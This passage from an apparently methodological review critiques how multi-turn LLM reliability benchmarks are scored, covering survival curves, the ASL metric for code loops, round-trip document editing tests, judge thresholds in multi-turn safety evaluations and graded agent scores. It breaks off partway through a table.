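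Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. Mittleman (2026), in *Immortal Person-Time Bias in Observational Studies*, describes a period in which the outcome can't occur by design, because people must survive to be classed at a given level of exposure. Similarly, a conversation must survive several challenges before its cumulative drift can be high.

Whether this affected the results depends on how the features entered each statistical model. The accelerated failure time models take a single set of features per conversation. If cumulative drift in that set is the total at the end of the conversation, the predictor partly reflects the conversation's length, and we would expect the reported 1.4-fold to 2.6-fold increase in survival time even if drift had no effect. The conversations seem to have had different lengths, since 36,951 isn't a multiple of eight or nine. Li and colleagues cite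 the agreement between the two families of model as evidence that the protective effect isn't a statistical artifact, but this evidence is weak if one family would have found the effect anyway.

The Cox results are harder to dismiss because the models update the features at every turn and compare conversations that have all reached the same turn. Length alone can't explain these results, but selection still can. If large jumps are dangerous, the conversations that survive several of them are the sturdy ones, like the tasks that C has left after round 1. They will fail less often from then on, even if the jumps did nothing to make them sturdier. The basic Cox model includes a term for hidden differences between conversations, which should reduce this problem, but the version that estimates the effect of drift separately for each language model omits that term.

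Li and colleagues write in the abstract on the conference's website that the pattern suggests "adaptation in conversations that survive multiple shifts". Selection alone would also explain the pattern.

Taken literally, one passage in the paper contradicts its claim that cumulative drift is protective. It gives a median survival of 4.2 rounds for the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift, against at least 7.8 for the low-risk group. The passage probably misdescribes how the conversations were grouped. Its results differ between statistical models, which suggests that the groups were sorted by predicted risk, since sorting by drift would have produced the same groups for every model.

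A fairer test would take only the conversations that survive four challenges, measure the drift up to that point, and see which fail in the next four. This would remove the effect of length but not of selection. To remove both, researchers could assign sequences of small or large jumps at random, keep the content of the challenges the same, and compare all conversations from the first turn. Until somebody does this, the claim that gradual drift protects a conversation is unproven.

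### A warning before the failure

Hazards can also be used to estimate the risk of failure during a conversation. If a conversation has survived to round t, its chance of failing within the next two rounds is 1 − S(t + 2)/S(t). For model A, this is 10% at the start and about 17% at round 8. For model B, it is zero through round 2, 25% at round 3 and 50% at round 4, so an alarm set at 20% would go off two rounds before the first failures.

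Li and colleagues built a monitor of this kind from their Weibull model and tested it on 140 past conversations. It raised at least one alarm in 76% of the 88 conversations that failed and in 19% of the 52 that didn't. For the failures it caught, the median warning time was two turns. A simpler alarm based on drift alone flagged 62% of the conversations that failed and 32% of those that didn't.

The monitor is clearly better than the simple alarm, but the test was lenient because it counted an alarm as correct if it came at any time before the failure, even though the alarm predicted a failure within two turns. Predictions in the last turns are also hard to judge, because at turn 7 only one turn remains in which to check them. *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs* (Xu, 2026) recommends that an n-year medical forecast have at least n years of possible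 follow-up after the latest input. By analogy, two-turn forecasts in this test should stop at turn 6.

The test sample is also oddly small, at 140 conversations. No conversation can have more than nine turns, so the 36,951 turns must come from more than 4,000 conversations, and a fifth of those would be over 800. 140 is exactly a fifth of 700, the number of questions, and it isn't clear which of the nine models the test conversations come from. No one acted on the alarms, so the test can't show whether a warning would have prevented any of the failures.

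### When one error ends the run

In some experiments, the first failure ends the run. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung let agents choose at each of 20 steps between waiting for a reward and claiming it, which ended the episode. Survival analysis suits that design because nothing can happen after the event. Most transformed code, documents and conversations can still be corrected after a failure, so the result depends on what the researchers count as the terminal event.

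In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained image-and-text models to resist harmful requests spread over up to ten turns. Another model, GPT-5-nano, scored the safety of each reply from −3 to 3, and a dialogue counted as failed at the first reply that scored below 2. Because the dialogues varied in length, estimating survival required the Kaplan-Meier method.

They also varied the threshold, which few studies do:

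| A dialogue fails at the first score below | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving ten turns, before training | 9% | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Surviving ten turns, after training | 80% | 74% | 71% | 42% |

The trained model is far ahead at every threshold, but its own survival ranges from 42% to 80% depending on which one is used. This is because of how the scoring instructions treat refusals. A reply that refuses a harmful request without offering help scores 0 or 1, and one that refuses correctly but lectures the user scores 2. The main threshold therefore counts a refusal without help as a safety failure, and the strictest threshold also counts a correct refusal that lectures. Only the threshold of 0 limits failures to replies that the judge considered harmful.

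A first-failure rule also magnifies mistakes by the judge. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of good replies, independently each time, a perfect model's accuracy curve stays at 98%, but its survival curve falls to 82% after ten turns because one such mistake ends a run. Hu and colleagues found that the judge agreed with human annotators on pass or fail for 89% of 200 dialogues, close to the 91% agreement among the humans.

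Their data also show how much recovery a survival curve can miss. In the smaller of their two trained models, 32.2% of dialogues contained an unsafe reply, but only 2.6% failed on the final turn. If both figures use the same standard, more than 90% of the dialogues with an unsafe reply had recovered by the final turn. Before training, 82.1% of the same model's dialogues contained an unsafe reply and 55.7% failed on the final turn, so only about a third had recovered. Training therefore improved recovery as well as resistance, but a survival curve would show only the improvement in resistance.

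Ignoring recovery may be the right choice when measuring safety. If a model gives dangerous instructions in turn 3, the user still has them after the model refuses in turn 4. A wrong answer that the model corrects before anyone uses it does much less damage.

*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) defines the end of a session so that a model can recover from a wrong answer. Its benchmark simulates a user who changes topics and adds, alters or drops requirements. The user has limited patience, which runs out by default after three failed turns in a row and is fully restored by a success. GPT-5 lasted 19.3 turns on average and satisfied every requirement in 14.1 of them, while Mistral Large 3 lasted 7.9 turns and did so in 3.9.

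The stopping rule prevents any session from ending before turn 3, however bad the model is, so a flat start to the survival curve isn't a sign of robustness. Jia and colleagues found the steepest losses around turns 4 and 11 and attribute them to the growing complexity of the conversation. The losses around turn 4 are partly a product of the rule, because they come just after sessions can first end. Growing complexity is a plausible explanation for the losses around turn 11, which the rule doesn't explain.

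The rule also lowers the measured recovery rate, which was under 30% for all ten models. Every completed session ends with three failures in a row, which count as two failed chances to recover. A model that made only one earlier mistake, and corrected it immediately, would score one recovery in three chances.

The ranking of models changes with the patience setting. Jia and colleagues measured how much correct work each model did before its session ended, giving partial credit for turns that met only some of the requirements. With a patience of one, where the first failure ends the session, Grok 4 Fast scored 3.53, Kimi K2 3.46 and Qwen3-235B 3.17. With a patience of three, Kimi K2 scored 7.82, Qwen3-235B 7.66 and Grok 4 Fast 7.29. Grok 4 Fast had the lowest recovery rate of the three, which may explain why it gained least from the higher patience, but with 150 dialogues these small differences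 could be chance.

Jia and colleagues also say that greater patience amplifies the gaps between models. The gap between GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick grew from 5.0 to 11.9, but the ratio between their scores fell slightly, from 3.5 to 3.3. The gap widened mostly because all the sessions were longer.

A first-failure rule can discard a lot of information. Suppose each task that model A loses is wrong only in the round where it first fails and is correct in every later round. A's survival curve still falls to 50%, and its restricted mean survival is still 7.25 rounds. But its accuracy is 95% in every round, so 95 of its 100 tasks are correct at round 10.

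When the accuracy and survival curves are plotted together, the gap between them at any depth is the share of runs that failed earlier but are now correct. For this version of A, that share would be 45% at round 10. Evaluators can measure it only if they let runs continue after the first error. The code loop of Fang and colleagues stops at the first failed test, so it doesn't record which programs the model would have repaired in the next round.

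## What happens when survival time and semantic drift are combined in one number?

In Fang and colleagues' code loop, each round produces a new task description and new code. By the time the code fails, the description's meaning may have changed a lot or hardly at all. Their score, Average Sustainable Loops (ASL), combines how long each task lasted with how similar the descriptions were at the point of failure. They argue that this lets researchers distinguish gradual drift from sudden collapse.

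They ran the loop on MBPP Plus, a set of 378 short Python tasks with large test suites. Each task stopped at its first failed test or after ten loops. The formula is:

ASL = (sum over i of n_i × i² × s_i) / (M × T)

T is the number of tasks, M is the maximum number of loops (ten), and i runs from 1 to M. n_i is the number of tasks whose last successful loop was loop i, and s_i is a similarity factor for those tasks. For a task that passed l loops, the factor is (l − 1 + r) / l, where r is a rating from 0 to 1, given by OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, of how similar the descriptions were at the failure. A task that passes all ten loops has no failure to rate, so its factor should be 1.

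In an earlier version of the study, o3-mini passed three loops of the consecutive-integers task (number 472 in the set) and failed the fourth. Under the formula above, the task would add 3² × 1 = 9 to the sum if GPT-4 Turbo detected no drift in the description, and 3² × 2/3 = 6 if it detected complete drift. A task that lasts all ten loops adds 100.

In the first loop, the model writes code from the original description, as it would in an ordinary pass@1 test. Ten loops therefore contain only nine rewrites. A task that fails in the first loop adds nothing, so ASL can't exceed ten times the pass@1 rate. A model that solves 60% of the tasks in the first loop can't score above 6, even if it never fails one of them later.

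### Results for 96 models

The 96 models range in size from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Over the ten loops, they lost between 2.65 and 47.62 percentage points, or 10 to 180 of the 378 tasks. ASL ranged from 1.107 to 7.786. The newest models that Fang and colleagues name, such as GPT-5-Codex and Claude Haiku 4.5, came out in autumn 2025, so the results may not hold for later models.

Ranking by ASL instead of pass@1 changed the position of 88 models (the paper's conclusion gives 85). OpenAI's o1, for example, fell nine places. Fang and colleagues conclude that initial programming skill does not correlate with sustained robustness.

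The changes in rank don't support that conclusion. If each of the 96 models swapped places with a neighbour, every rank would change, but the correlation between the two rankings would still be 0.999. Many of the models probably also have scores so close that chance could reorder them.

The way ASL is defined also ties it closely to pass@1. The model with the smallest drop lost 10 tasks, and each lost task can lower the sum by at most 100 points, so its ASL must be within 0.27 of ten times its pass@1 rate. To rank models on robustness alone, one could use the share of initially solved tasks that were still correct at the end.

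### What squaring the loops rewards

Fang and colleagues describe ASL in their abstract as an average number of loops. They also read it that way when they estimate the cost of the test from the mean score of 6.38. But the formula squares the loops before averaging them. If every similarity factor is 1, then:

ASL = (mean² + variance) / M

The mean and variance are calculated from the number of loops each task passes, with survivors counted as ten. ASL rises when tasks last longer on average, and also when their lifetimes vary more. If every task passes seven loops, ASL is 4.9. If 70% of tasks pass ten loops and the other 30% pass none, the mean is still seven, but ASL is 7.0.

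The table applies the formula to the three invented models and to two new ones, ignoring drift.

| | Mean loops | Variance | ASL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (steady decline) | 7.25 | 11.7 | 6.425 |
| Model B (collapse in rounds 5 and 6) | 7.25 | 7.7 | 6.025 |
| Model C (half the tasks lost in round 1) | 5.00 | 25.0 | 5.000 |
| 27.5% of tasks lost in round 1, none later | 7.25 | 19.9 | 7.250 |
| Every task lost in round 8 | 7.00 | 0 | 4.900 |

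ASL separates A from B, which the area under the curve and restricted mean survival don't, but a higher ASL doesn't reliably mean a more gradual decline. A declines steadily and scores higher than B, which collapses suddenly. But the model that loses 27.5% of its tasks in round 1 collapses as suddenly as B and scores higher than A. All three have the same mean, 7.25.

The last two named cases in the table could also mislead a buyer. Model C scores slightly higher than the model whose tasks all last seven loops. But a buyer who needs five rewrites would get correct code for every task from the lower-scoring model and for only half the tasks from C.

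We can also see the problem by counting points loop by loop. A task gets 1 point for passing the first loop, 3 more for the second, 5 more for the third, and so on up to 19 more for the tenth. ASL is therefore ten times a weighted area under the survival curve, with more weight on later loops. Loops 6 to 10 account for 75% of the weight, and the score has the same weaknesses as any other weighted area.

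In the earlier version of the study, with 17 models and no similarity factor, Fang and colleagues defended the squaring by comparing it with a plain average:

| | Average loops | ASL with squares |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.495 | 7.320 |
| o1 | 7.463 | 7.288 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.418 | 7.356 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.418 | 7.385 |

Qwen's model solved fewer tasks than o4-mini or o1 in the early loops, but its curve stayed almost flat while theirs fell. Squaring ranks it first among these four, which Fang and colleagues take as evidence that squaring measures robustness better.

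They have a point, since Qwen's model did keep more of what it started with. The gap between the two columns shows why squaring helps it. A task that fails at once or never fails adds nothing to the gap, while one that fails after five loops adds the most. The gap is 0.033 for Qwen's model and 0.175 for o4-mini, so Qwen's model had fewer failures partway through. (The figures imply that at most 14 of its 378 tasks failed after passing the first loop. That is under 4%, although the same version of the study gives 5.01 points as the smallest drop for any model, so one of the figures must be wrong.)

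Dividing the number of tasks each model got right in loop 10 by the number it got right in loop 1 would be a more direct way than squaring to measure how much performance it kept.

### What the similarity rating adds

A loop can fail because the description has legitimately evolved into a different task, or because the model fails even though the description has barely changed. Fang and colleagues call the second case "sudden model collapse under minimal perturbation", which is the unprovoked failure described in section 1. They argue that the similarity factor lets ASL distinguish the two cases.

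The formula does treat them differently, but it gives the higher score to the sudden collapse. Here is what one task adds to the sum, before dividing by M × T:

| Loops passed before failing | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drift at the failure (r = 1) | 1 | 4 | 25 | 81 |
| Some drift (r = 0.5) | 0.5 | 3 | 22.5 | 76.5 |
| Complete drift (r = 0) | 0 | 2 | 20 | 72 |

A reader who wants to avoid models that break without warning would expect the score to fall, not rise, when a model describes its code faithfully but then fails to write it again. One could defend the higher score as credit for the faithful description, which is reasonable to reward.

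The rating also matters less the longer a task lasts. Complete drift removes all the credit from a task that passed one loop, but only a ninth from one that passed nine. A task that lasts one loop longer than another always scores more, even with complete drift.

For model B, the rating can change ASL by at most 0.225, from 6.025 if none of its 50 failures involved drift to 5.800 if all of them involved complete drift. Three more tasks surviving to the end instead of failing after four loops would make up the difference. Someone who sees only the final score can't tell whether B had unusually faithful descriptions or a few more surviving tasks.

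The rating may also make slow drift look like a sudden collapse. The account of the human audit, described below, suggests that GPT-4 Turbo compares each description in the loop with the previous one. If so, a description could move far from the original in nine small steps and still get a high rating at the failure. A rating against the original description would catch the drift but wouldn't show whether the change came all at once, so an evaluator would need both ratings.

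To preserve the distinction between gradual and sudden failure, the evaluator should publish the number of tasks that failed in each loop. Together with the number of survivors, that makes only eleven figures, which are enough to draw the survival curve and calculate the hazards. The evaluator should report the similarity ratings separately, grouped by the loop in which the tasks failed. If B's ratings were all near 1, readers would see a sudden collapse in loops 5 and 6 with little change in the descriptions just before it. If they were near 0, readers would know to look for a problem in the descriptions.

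### Did the descriptions cause the failures?

Fang and colleagues also tried to find out which half of the loop caused the failures. They had another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, classify 5,487 failures from loops 2 to 10. It classified a failure as a summarisation failure if the new description had lost a requirement, become ambiguous or changed the logic, and as a generation failure if the description still specified the same behaviour but the code failed.

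GPT-5.2 attributed 3,438 of the failures (62.7%) to generation and 2,049 (37.3%) to summarisation. This doesn't fit well with Fang and colleagues' suggestion that the loop identifies a "robustness threshold" at which accumulated semantic drift triggers failure. By their own classification, most failures happened while the description was still functionally equivalent to the original.

However, the classification may undercount failures caused by the descriptions. It treats a description as equivalent even if it adds stricter requirements for how to solve the task. In one case, a general request to find the largest sum became a request to use Kadane's algorithm, a specific method for that problem. In another, the new description required a dynamic programming table. If a model then got the required method wrong, the classification would count this as a generation failure, even though the model's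 own description had made the task harder.

This kind of over-specification seems common among the rewordings that cause failures. Fang and colleagues sorted 46 descriptions that had made several models fail. They found that 19 imposed an algorithm or other implementation details, 17 restated the task in more formal or wordy language, and 10 changed a definition, removed a hint or reversed a condition. In one of the worst cases, 18 of 30 strong models solved the original task but failed the reworded one.

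These labels may be more useful to developers than the similarity factor because, unlike ASL, they show whether a model needs to improve at summarizing or coding. It needs to summarize better if it keeps adding unnecessary requirements, and to code better if it fails on a plain, correct description.

### How stable the score is

Fang and colleagues checked the similarity ratings by having three software engineering experts review 100 randomly chosen steps of the loop. The experts agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on 92% of them. With a sample this size, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 85% to 96%.

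The experts saw GPT-4 Turbo's rating before deciding whether it was reasonable, which probably made agreement more likely. Having them rate the descriptions without seeing its rating would be a stricter test. The sample also covered steps from the whole loop, but only ratings at failures affect ASL, and these may be harder to judge.

The experts also looked for signs that GPT-4 Turbo favoured particular kinds of model. They had 100 steps spread over 96 models, or about one per model, which is far too few to detect any but a very large bias. GPT-4 Turbo was also one of the models tested, so it rated its own descriptions. Fang and colleagues plan to use several judges in future.

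The rankings changed little when the settings changed. The rank correlation was 0.951 across different prompts and 0.974 across different temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is). In the earlier version of the study, the average score over 17 models was 6.64 at the least random setting and 6.48 at a temperature of 0.2.

These checks suggest that ASL ranks models similarly when the test is repeated, which is necessary for a useful score. But high correlations are easy to get when the models differ as much as these do. A model that scores 1.1 will stay below one that scores 7.8 under almost any settings, even if the leading models change places. Because ASL depends so heavily on first-loop accuracy, the correlations could also be high even if the order in which models lose tasks later were mostly noise. Repeating the analysis with the share of initially solved tasks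 that survive would test this. None of these checks compares ASL with reliability in actual use.

### Translating code instead of describing it

In a variant of the loop, the model translates a program from one programming language to the next without describing it in words. The version with 17 models used 375 tasks and translated each program from Python to PHP, Ruby, JavaScript, Perl and back to Python. A task stopped at the first translation that failed its tests.

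The models lost between 32.00 and 54.13 points over the five translations, compared with 5.01 to 19.31 points over the ten loops of the main test. ASL ranged from 1.29 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to 2.89 for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from the main loop, because the highest possible score is M, which is five here. Divided by M, GPT-4.1's score is about 0.58 here and 0.74 in the main loop.

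The larger losses may come from differences between the languages and their test suites, rather than from translation doing more damage with each step. Each step uses a different language, so a drop at Perl could mean that errors have built up or that the model is bad at Perl. Running the languages in several orders would help separate these explanations. Fang and colleagues chose the intermediate languages at random and saw no significant difference between two selections, which is somewhat reassuring, but the fixed order still ties each depth to one language.

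One example also shows that a failure can surface long after the error that caused it. GPT-4.1 had to reverse the order of the words in a text, and its original Python program ignored extra spaces between words. The PHP translation split the text at every single space, so it would keep the extra ones. The Ruby command happened to ignore them again, but the JavaScript and Perl versions kept them. Fang and colleagues present the task as failing on the return to Python, where the program also kept the extra spaces.

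If that difference caused the failure, the model introduced the error in the first translation, but the tests didn't catch it until the fifth. ASL would count the four steps before that as successful. An apparent late, sudden collapse may then be an early error that the earlier tests weren't strict enough to catch.

Fang and colleagues also counted how many programs were correct in each language regardless of earlier failures, which gives an accuracy curve instead of a survival curve. The final pass rate was somewhat higher than under the stopping rule, so some programs recovered, but the models still lost a lot of accuracy.

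### Earlier tests that kept the measures apart

Fang and colleagues compare their method with IdentityChain, which *Beyond Accuracy* (Min, Ding and colleagues, 2023) introduced for the same kind of loop. Its measure, Test Output Match, is the share of test cases on which two successive programs produce the same output, including any error messages. A model counts as self-consistent on a task if the outputs match at every step, whether or not they are correct.

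This is the basis of Fang and colleagues' objection about the flawed search for a unique element (task 119 in the set). IdentityChain could give the search a high score for being consistently wrong, while ASL gives it zero. The objection is fair for the basic self-consistency score, but Min and colleagues also report strong self-consistency, which requires the first program to be correct, so the flawed search would fail that test too.

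Nor is IdentityChain limited to a single round trip, as the earlier version of Fang and colleagues' study describes it. Min and colleagues ran chains of five steps on 11 models. These are some of their results on HumanEvalPlus, another set of Python tasks, for models from 2023 and early 2024:

| | Pass@1 | Self-consistent for five steps | Also correct at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 81.0% | 68.1% | 59.5% |
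| GPT-4 | 74.8% | 76.1% | 63.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.8% | 50.3% | 40.5% |

The last column is the strong self-consistency score, which is the height of the survival curve after five rewrites. GPT-4 Turbo starts ahead of GPT-4 but finishes behind it. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 start only three points apart, but GPT-4 keeps 85% of the tasks it initially solved and GPT-3.5 keeps 56%.

Subtracting the last column from the one before it gives the share of tasks on which a model was consistently wrong. This was 12.3% for GPT-4, so about a sixth of its consistent results were wrong. Fang and colleagues are right to worry about this, but publishing the scores separately already addresses it and shows how much each model lost after starting correctly.

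Min and colleagues also made an observation relevant to the squared loops. They used greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most likely next word, so if a program or description comes back exactly as it was one step earlier, the model will keep repeating itself. They therefore stop the chain early and count it as consistent from that point on.

Fang and colleagues also use greedy decoding in their main test. A task that settles into such a repetition in loop 3 would therefore pass loops 4 to 10 without being tested on anything new, yet those loops account for 91 of its 100 points. This weakens the argument that later loops deserve more weight because they put more stress on the model. Commercial models aren't always perfectly repeatable, so some variation may remain. It would help to know how many of the surviving tasks had stopped changing.

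The two tests also give the model different information. Min and colleagues replace the function's name with "func" after the first step, because a name such as "has_close_elements" can reveal the task even if the description is poor. In the consecutive-integers example, the rewritten description still came with the original function name, "check_Consecutive", and a sample test. Some tasks may therefore survive because the model can infer the task from the name.

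Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, offer a way to measure that kind of help. Their test starts with existing code and makes one round trip. The model describes a piece of code, a comment with the description replaces that piece, and the model then has to fill it in again. Round-trip correctness is the average result over several attempts:

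RTC = (sum of sim) / (N_f × N_b)

N_f is the number of descriptions, N_b is the number of programs written from each one, and sim is 1 if a new program passes the unit tests and 0 if it doesn't. Because the original code comes from outside the model, a model can't score well just by repeating its own mistake. Allamanis and colleagues limit descriptions to 128 characters, which makes it harder for a model to copy the code into the description.

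They then repeat the test with an uninformative comment, "TODO: Implement.", in place of the description. The forward lift is the difference between the two results. On HumanEval, an earlier version of the same set of tasks, DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter coding model scored 40.2% with a lift of 30.4 points, so it solved about 10% of the tasks without a useful description. Google's PaLM 2-S scored 8.3% with a lift of −0.2 points, so its descriptions didn't help.

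Round-trip correctness had a correlation of 0.96 with pass@1 across seven models. Allamanis and colleagues see this as an advantage because they want a substitute for tests that need human-written descriptions. If a robustness score correlated this strongly with pass@1, there would be reason to ask what it adds to pass@1.

The forward lift would be easy to add to the code loop. An evaluator could give the model the function name and sample test without the description, and count how many tasks it still solves. If it solved most of the tasks that survive ten loops, their survival would be weak evidence of how well the descriptions had kept their meaning.

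## What do graded scores and signals from within a run add?

Unlike a pass/fail mark, a graded score taken after every step can show whether a single run declined slowly or plunged.

DELEGATE-52, the document test by Laban and colleagues, uses such a score on a large scale. It covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, recipes, crystallography and sheet music, with 310 sets of real documents. Each set has a starting document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, usually five to ten possible edits, and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related material that the model doesn't need. The model makes each edit in a fresh session, with no memory of earlier edits.

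### Scoring an edit by undoing it

Scoring an edit normally requires a correct version to compare it with, and somebody has to prepare one for every edit. Because the model in this test has to undo each edit straight afterwards, the original document can serve instead. If s is the original and ŝ is the version after k interactions (k/2 round trips), the reconstruction score is:

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ)

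Here sim is a similarity between 0 and 1, shown in the results multiplied by 100. It is always measured against the original, not the previous version.

A separate program for each domain splits the document into its parts and compares them. For a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg leaves the score unchanged, while changing it to 800 g lowers the score. To check the programs, Laban and colleagues deleted parts of documents and required the score to fall at least in proportion to the amount deleted.

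Laban and colleagues also tried general-purpose measures, which would not have required writing 52 programs. The best was GPT 5.4 acting as a judge. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the domain scores, but only 0.47 among documents close to the original length. Because they treat their own scores as the truth, these correlations show that the two methods disagree but not which one is right. Still, they plausibly explain the disagreement by saying that a judge tends to overrate a document that looks like the original but contains a few serious errors.

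### Nineteen models over 20 interactions

All 19 models lost content, about half of it on average. These are the mean scores for six of them:

| Interactions | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 91.4 | 86.6 | 82.2 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 86.8 | 79.5 | 76.3 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 85.4 | 79.4 | 74.6 | 71.5 |
| Grok 4 | 91.7 | 78.5 | 69.0 | 65.4 | 59.3 |
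| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4 | 59.8 | 46.1 | 40.7 | 35.5 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 23.9 | 18.8 | 16.5 | 14.7 |

The versions of GPT 4o and GPT 5.4 in the test are only 16 months apart, so these figures will date quickly.

The averages hide large differences between domains. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a domain if it still scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, met this standard in 11 of the 52 domains. Python was the only domain in which most models met it.

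Short tests understate the effect of harder conditions. With documents of 1,000 tokens, GPT 5.4 scored 97.3 after two interactions and 91.4 after 20. With documents of 10,000 tokens, it scored 90.1 and 59.9, so a gap of about seven points had grown to more than 30. (There were only five documents of each size, so the exact figures are uncertain.)

Tools didn't help either. Four GPT models that could read and write files and run Python code scored about three to nine points lower at the end than they did without tools. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a follow-up from Microsoft, where Laban and colleagues work, cautions that this set-up was simplified and doesn't represent products built for a particular kind of work.

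A graded score also lets researchers roughly divide the damage into missing and wrong content. If a ledger had 100 entries, and the final version has 90 entries and a score of 70, Laban and colleagues attribute 10 points to deletion and 20 to corruption. By this count, deletion accounts for 70% to 73% of the losses of the weakest models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. The method counts entries without matching them, so a model that dropped five entries and invented five others would show no deletion.

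### Large losses in a few round trips

Critical failures, in which a document loses ten points or more in one round trip, account for most of the damage (Section 1), and that damage is spread unevenly across documents. GPT 5.4 lost an average of 26.4 points per run to critical failures, but only 55% of its runs had one, so the affected runs lost an average of about 48 points this way. Smaller losses totaled only 6.3 points per run over all ten round trips. A document that avoided critical failures therefore probably still scored around 90 at the end, well above the mean of 71.5.

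This is good evidence of sudden drops in the stronger models. If GPT 5.4 had lost its 28.5 points evenly, it would have lost fewer than three per round trip and had no critical failures. The evidence is less informative about the weakest models. GPT 5 Nano lost about 70 points in the first round trip, so nearly all its losses were bound to count as critical.

The size of a plunge also depends on how heavily the score penalises each error. If one missing bracket makes a file unreadable to the scoring program, the score may collapse even though a person could fix the file in seconds. Laban and colleagues looked for such cases and made the programs more tolerant, but they acknowledge that some imperfections probably remain. It would help to know how many critical failures came from one small error and how many from widespread damage.

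Documents sometimes recovered some of the points they had lost. GPT 5.4's losses added up to 32.7 points per run, but its mean score fell by only 28.5, so its documents regained about four points. Mistral Large 3's documents regained about eight points.

The share of runs with at least one critical failure, which Laban and colleagues report after every round trip, can be converted into hazards of a first critical failure:

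| Hazard at round trip (%) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT 5.4 | 14 | 11 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT 5 | 15 | 17 | 18 | 15 | 14 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

(The conversion is approximate. For two other models, the reported share falls slightly at some points, which can't happen if the same runs continue throughout, so some runs must be missing at later depths.)

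None of the three models has a depth at which the hazard suddenly jumps, so the plunges aren't evidence of a cliff. Gemini's risk is lower than GPT 5.4's in almost every round trip, so its first failures come later on average. This could explain the delay in critical failures that Laban and colleagues report for stronger models, without assuming that problems build up before a failure.

The test's design may explain the lower hazards near the end. Each set of documents has about seven edits, so by the seventh or eighth round trip many runs are repeating edits. Repeated edits do much less damage. When Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 repeat a single edit ten times, its score fell by 6.0 points in the first round trip and by only 6.9 in the other nine combined. Its final score was 87.1, compared with 66.9 when the same documents went through varied edits.

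The hazards could also decline because the fragile documents fail early and leave the sturdier ones. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need enough different edits to fill all ten round trips. Until then, the flattening curves aren't good evidence that models become safer over more round trips. A longer test of 100 interactions has the same problem. GPT 5.4 lost about 27 points in the first 20 interactions and 14 in the next 80, but nearly all of those 80 repeated earlier edits.

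### What a round trip doesn't show

The reconstruction score doesn't measure the document in the middle of a round trip, which is the one the user asked for. A model that returns the ledger unchanged both times gets a perfect score without doing any work.

To check whether models were skipping edits, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 editing steps. It classified 93.8% as full or partial attempts and only 3.0% as unchanged, empty or unrelated to the task, so outright skipping seems rare.

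Partial edits are a bigger concern. They made up 16.7% of the sampled steps, and Laban and colleagues suspect that they inflate the scores, because a simpler edit is easier to undo. The data don't clearly support this, since partial edits were least common among perfect scores (9.5%) and rose to about 20% among middling and low ones. A half-finished edit may be harder to reverse. The 16.7% also doesn't apply directly to the main experiment, because the researchers drew the sample from five score ranges, which can give low scores more weight than they have in the full results.

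Errors can also cancel each other out. Laban and colleagues consider this very unlikely because models are partly random and don't produce errors that systematically undo each other. That is reasonable for random slips, but less so for misunderstandings, which a model can repeat. Suppose a model converts a ledger from dollars to euros at the wrong exchange rate, then uses the same rate to convert it back. The ledger matches the original and gets a perfect score, even though every figure in the euro version was wrong.

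The method also excludes much ordinary editing, such as shortening a report or improving its style, because nobody can reverse it. Laban and colleagues make more edits reversible by having models keep records. For example, a model that reorders the sections of a document can save the original order in a separate file.

The score is therefore best read as a measure of how well a model preserves content. Microsoft similarly notes that the measure of corruption did not include task completion or user satisfaction.

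One remedy is to score the edits as well. *ACEdit* (2026), which presents a method for editing images over many turns, uses a test with ten cumulative edits that are never reversed. A judge model rates how well the final image follows the instructions and, separately, how well it preserves everything else, so an editor that did nothing would score well on preservation but badly on following instructions. A document test could also score the edits by checking the intermediate versions, but someone would then have to supply the reference answers that the round trip was designed to avoid.

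### Partial credit on long tasks

*Beyond pass@1*, by Khanal, Tao and Zhou, uses a graded score for agents. The researchers gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. They grouped the tasks by how long a person would need, as short (up to 5 minutes), medium (5 to 30), long (30 to 120) or very long (over 120). Each model attempted each task three times in a plain loop of reasoning and tool calls, and three times with a notepad for storing observations. This produced 23,392 completed attempts. The notepad didn't improve any model's graded score on the longer tasks, and the results below are for the plain loop.

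Their Graceful Degradation Score (GDS) divides a task into three to six subtasks with weights that add up to 1. An attempt's score is the total weight of the subtasks it completed correctly:

GDS = sum over i of w_i × c_i

w_i is the weight of subtask i, and c_i is 1 if the agent completed it and 0 if it didn't. In one task, a web application wastes time by running a separate database query for every order. Finding the cause is worth 0.25, reducing the number of queries 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20 and passing the test suite 0.20. An agent could therefore score 0.80 with a fix that fails its tests, which a user might consider worthless.

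This table gives pass@1 followed by GDS for three of the models:

| Pass@1 / GDS | Short | Medium | Long | Very long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
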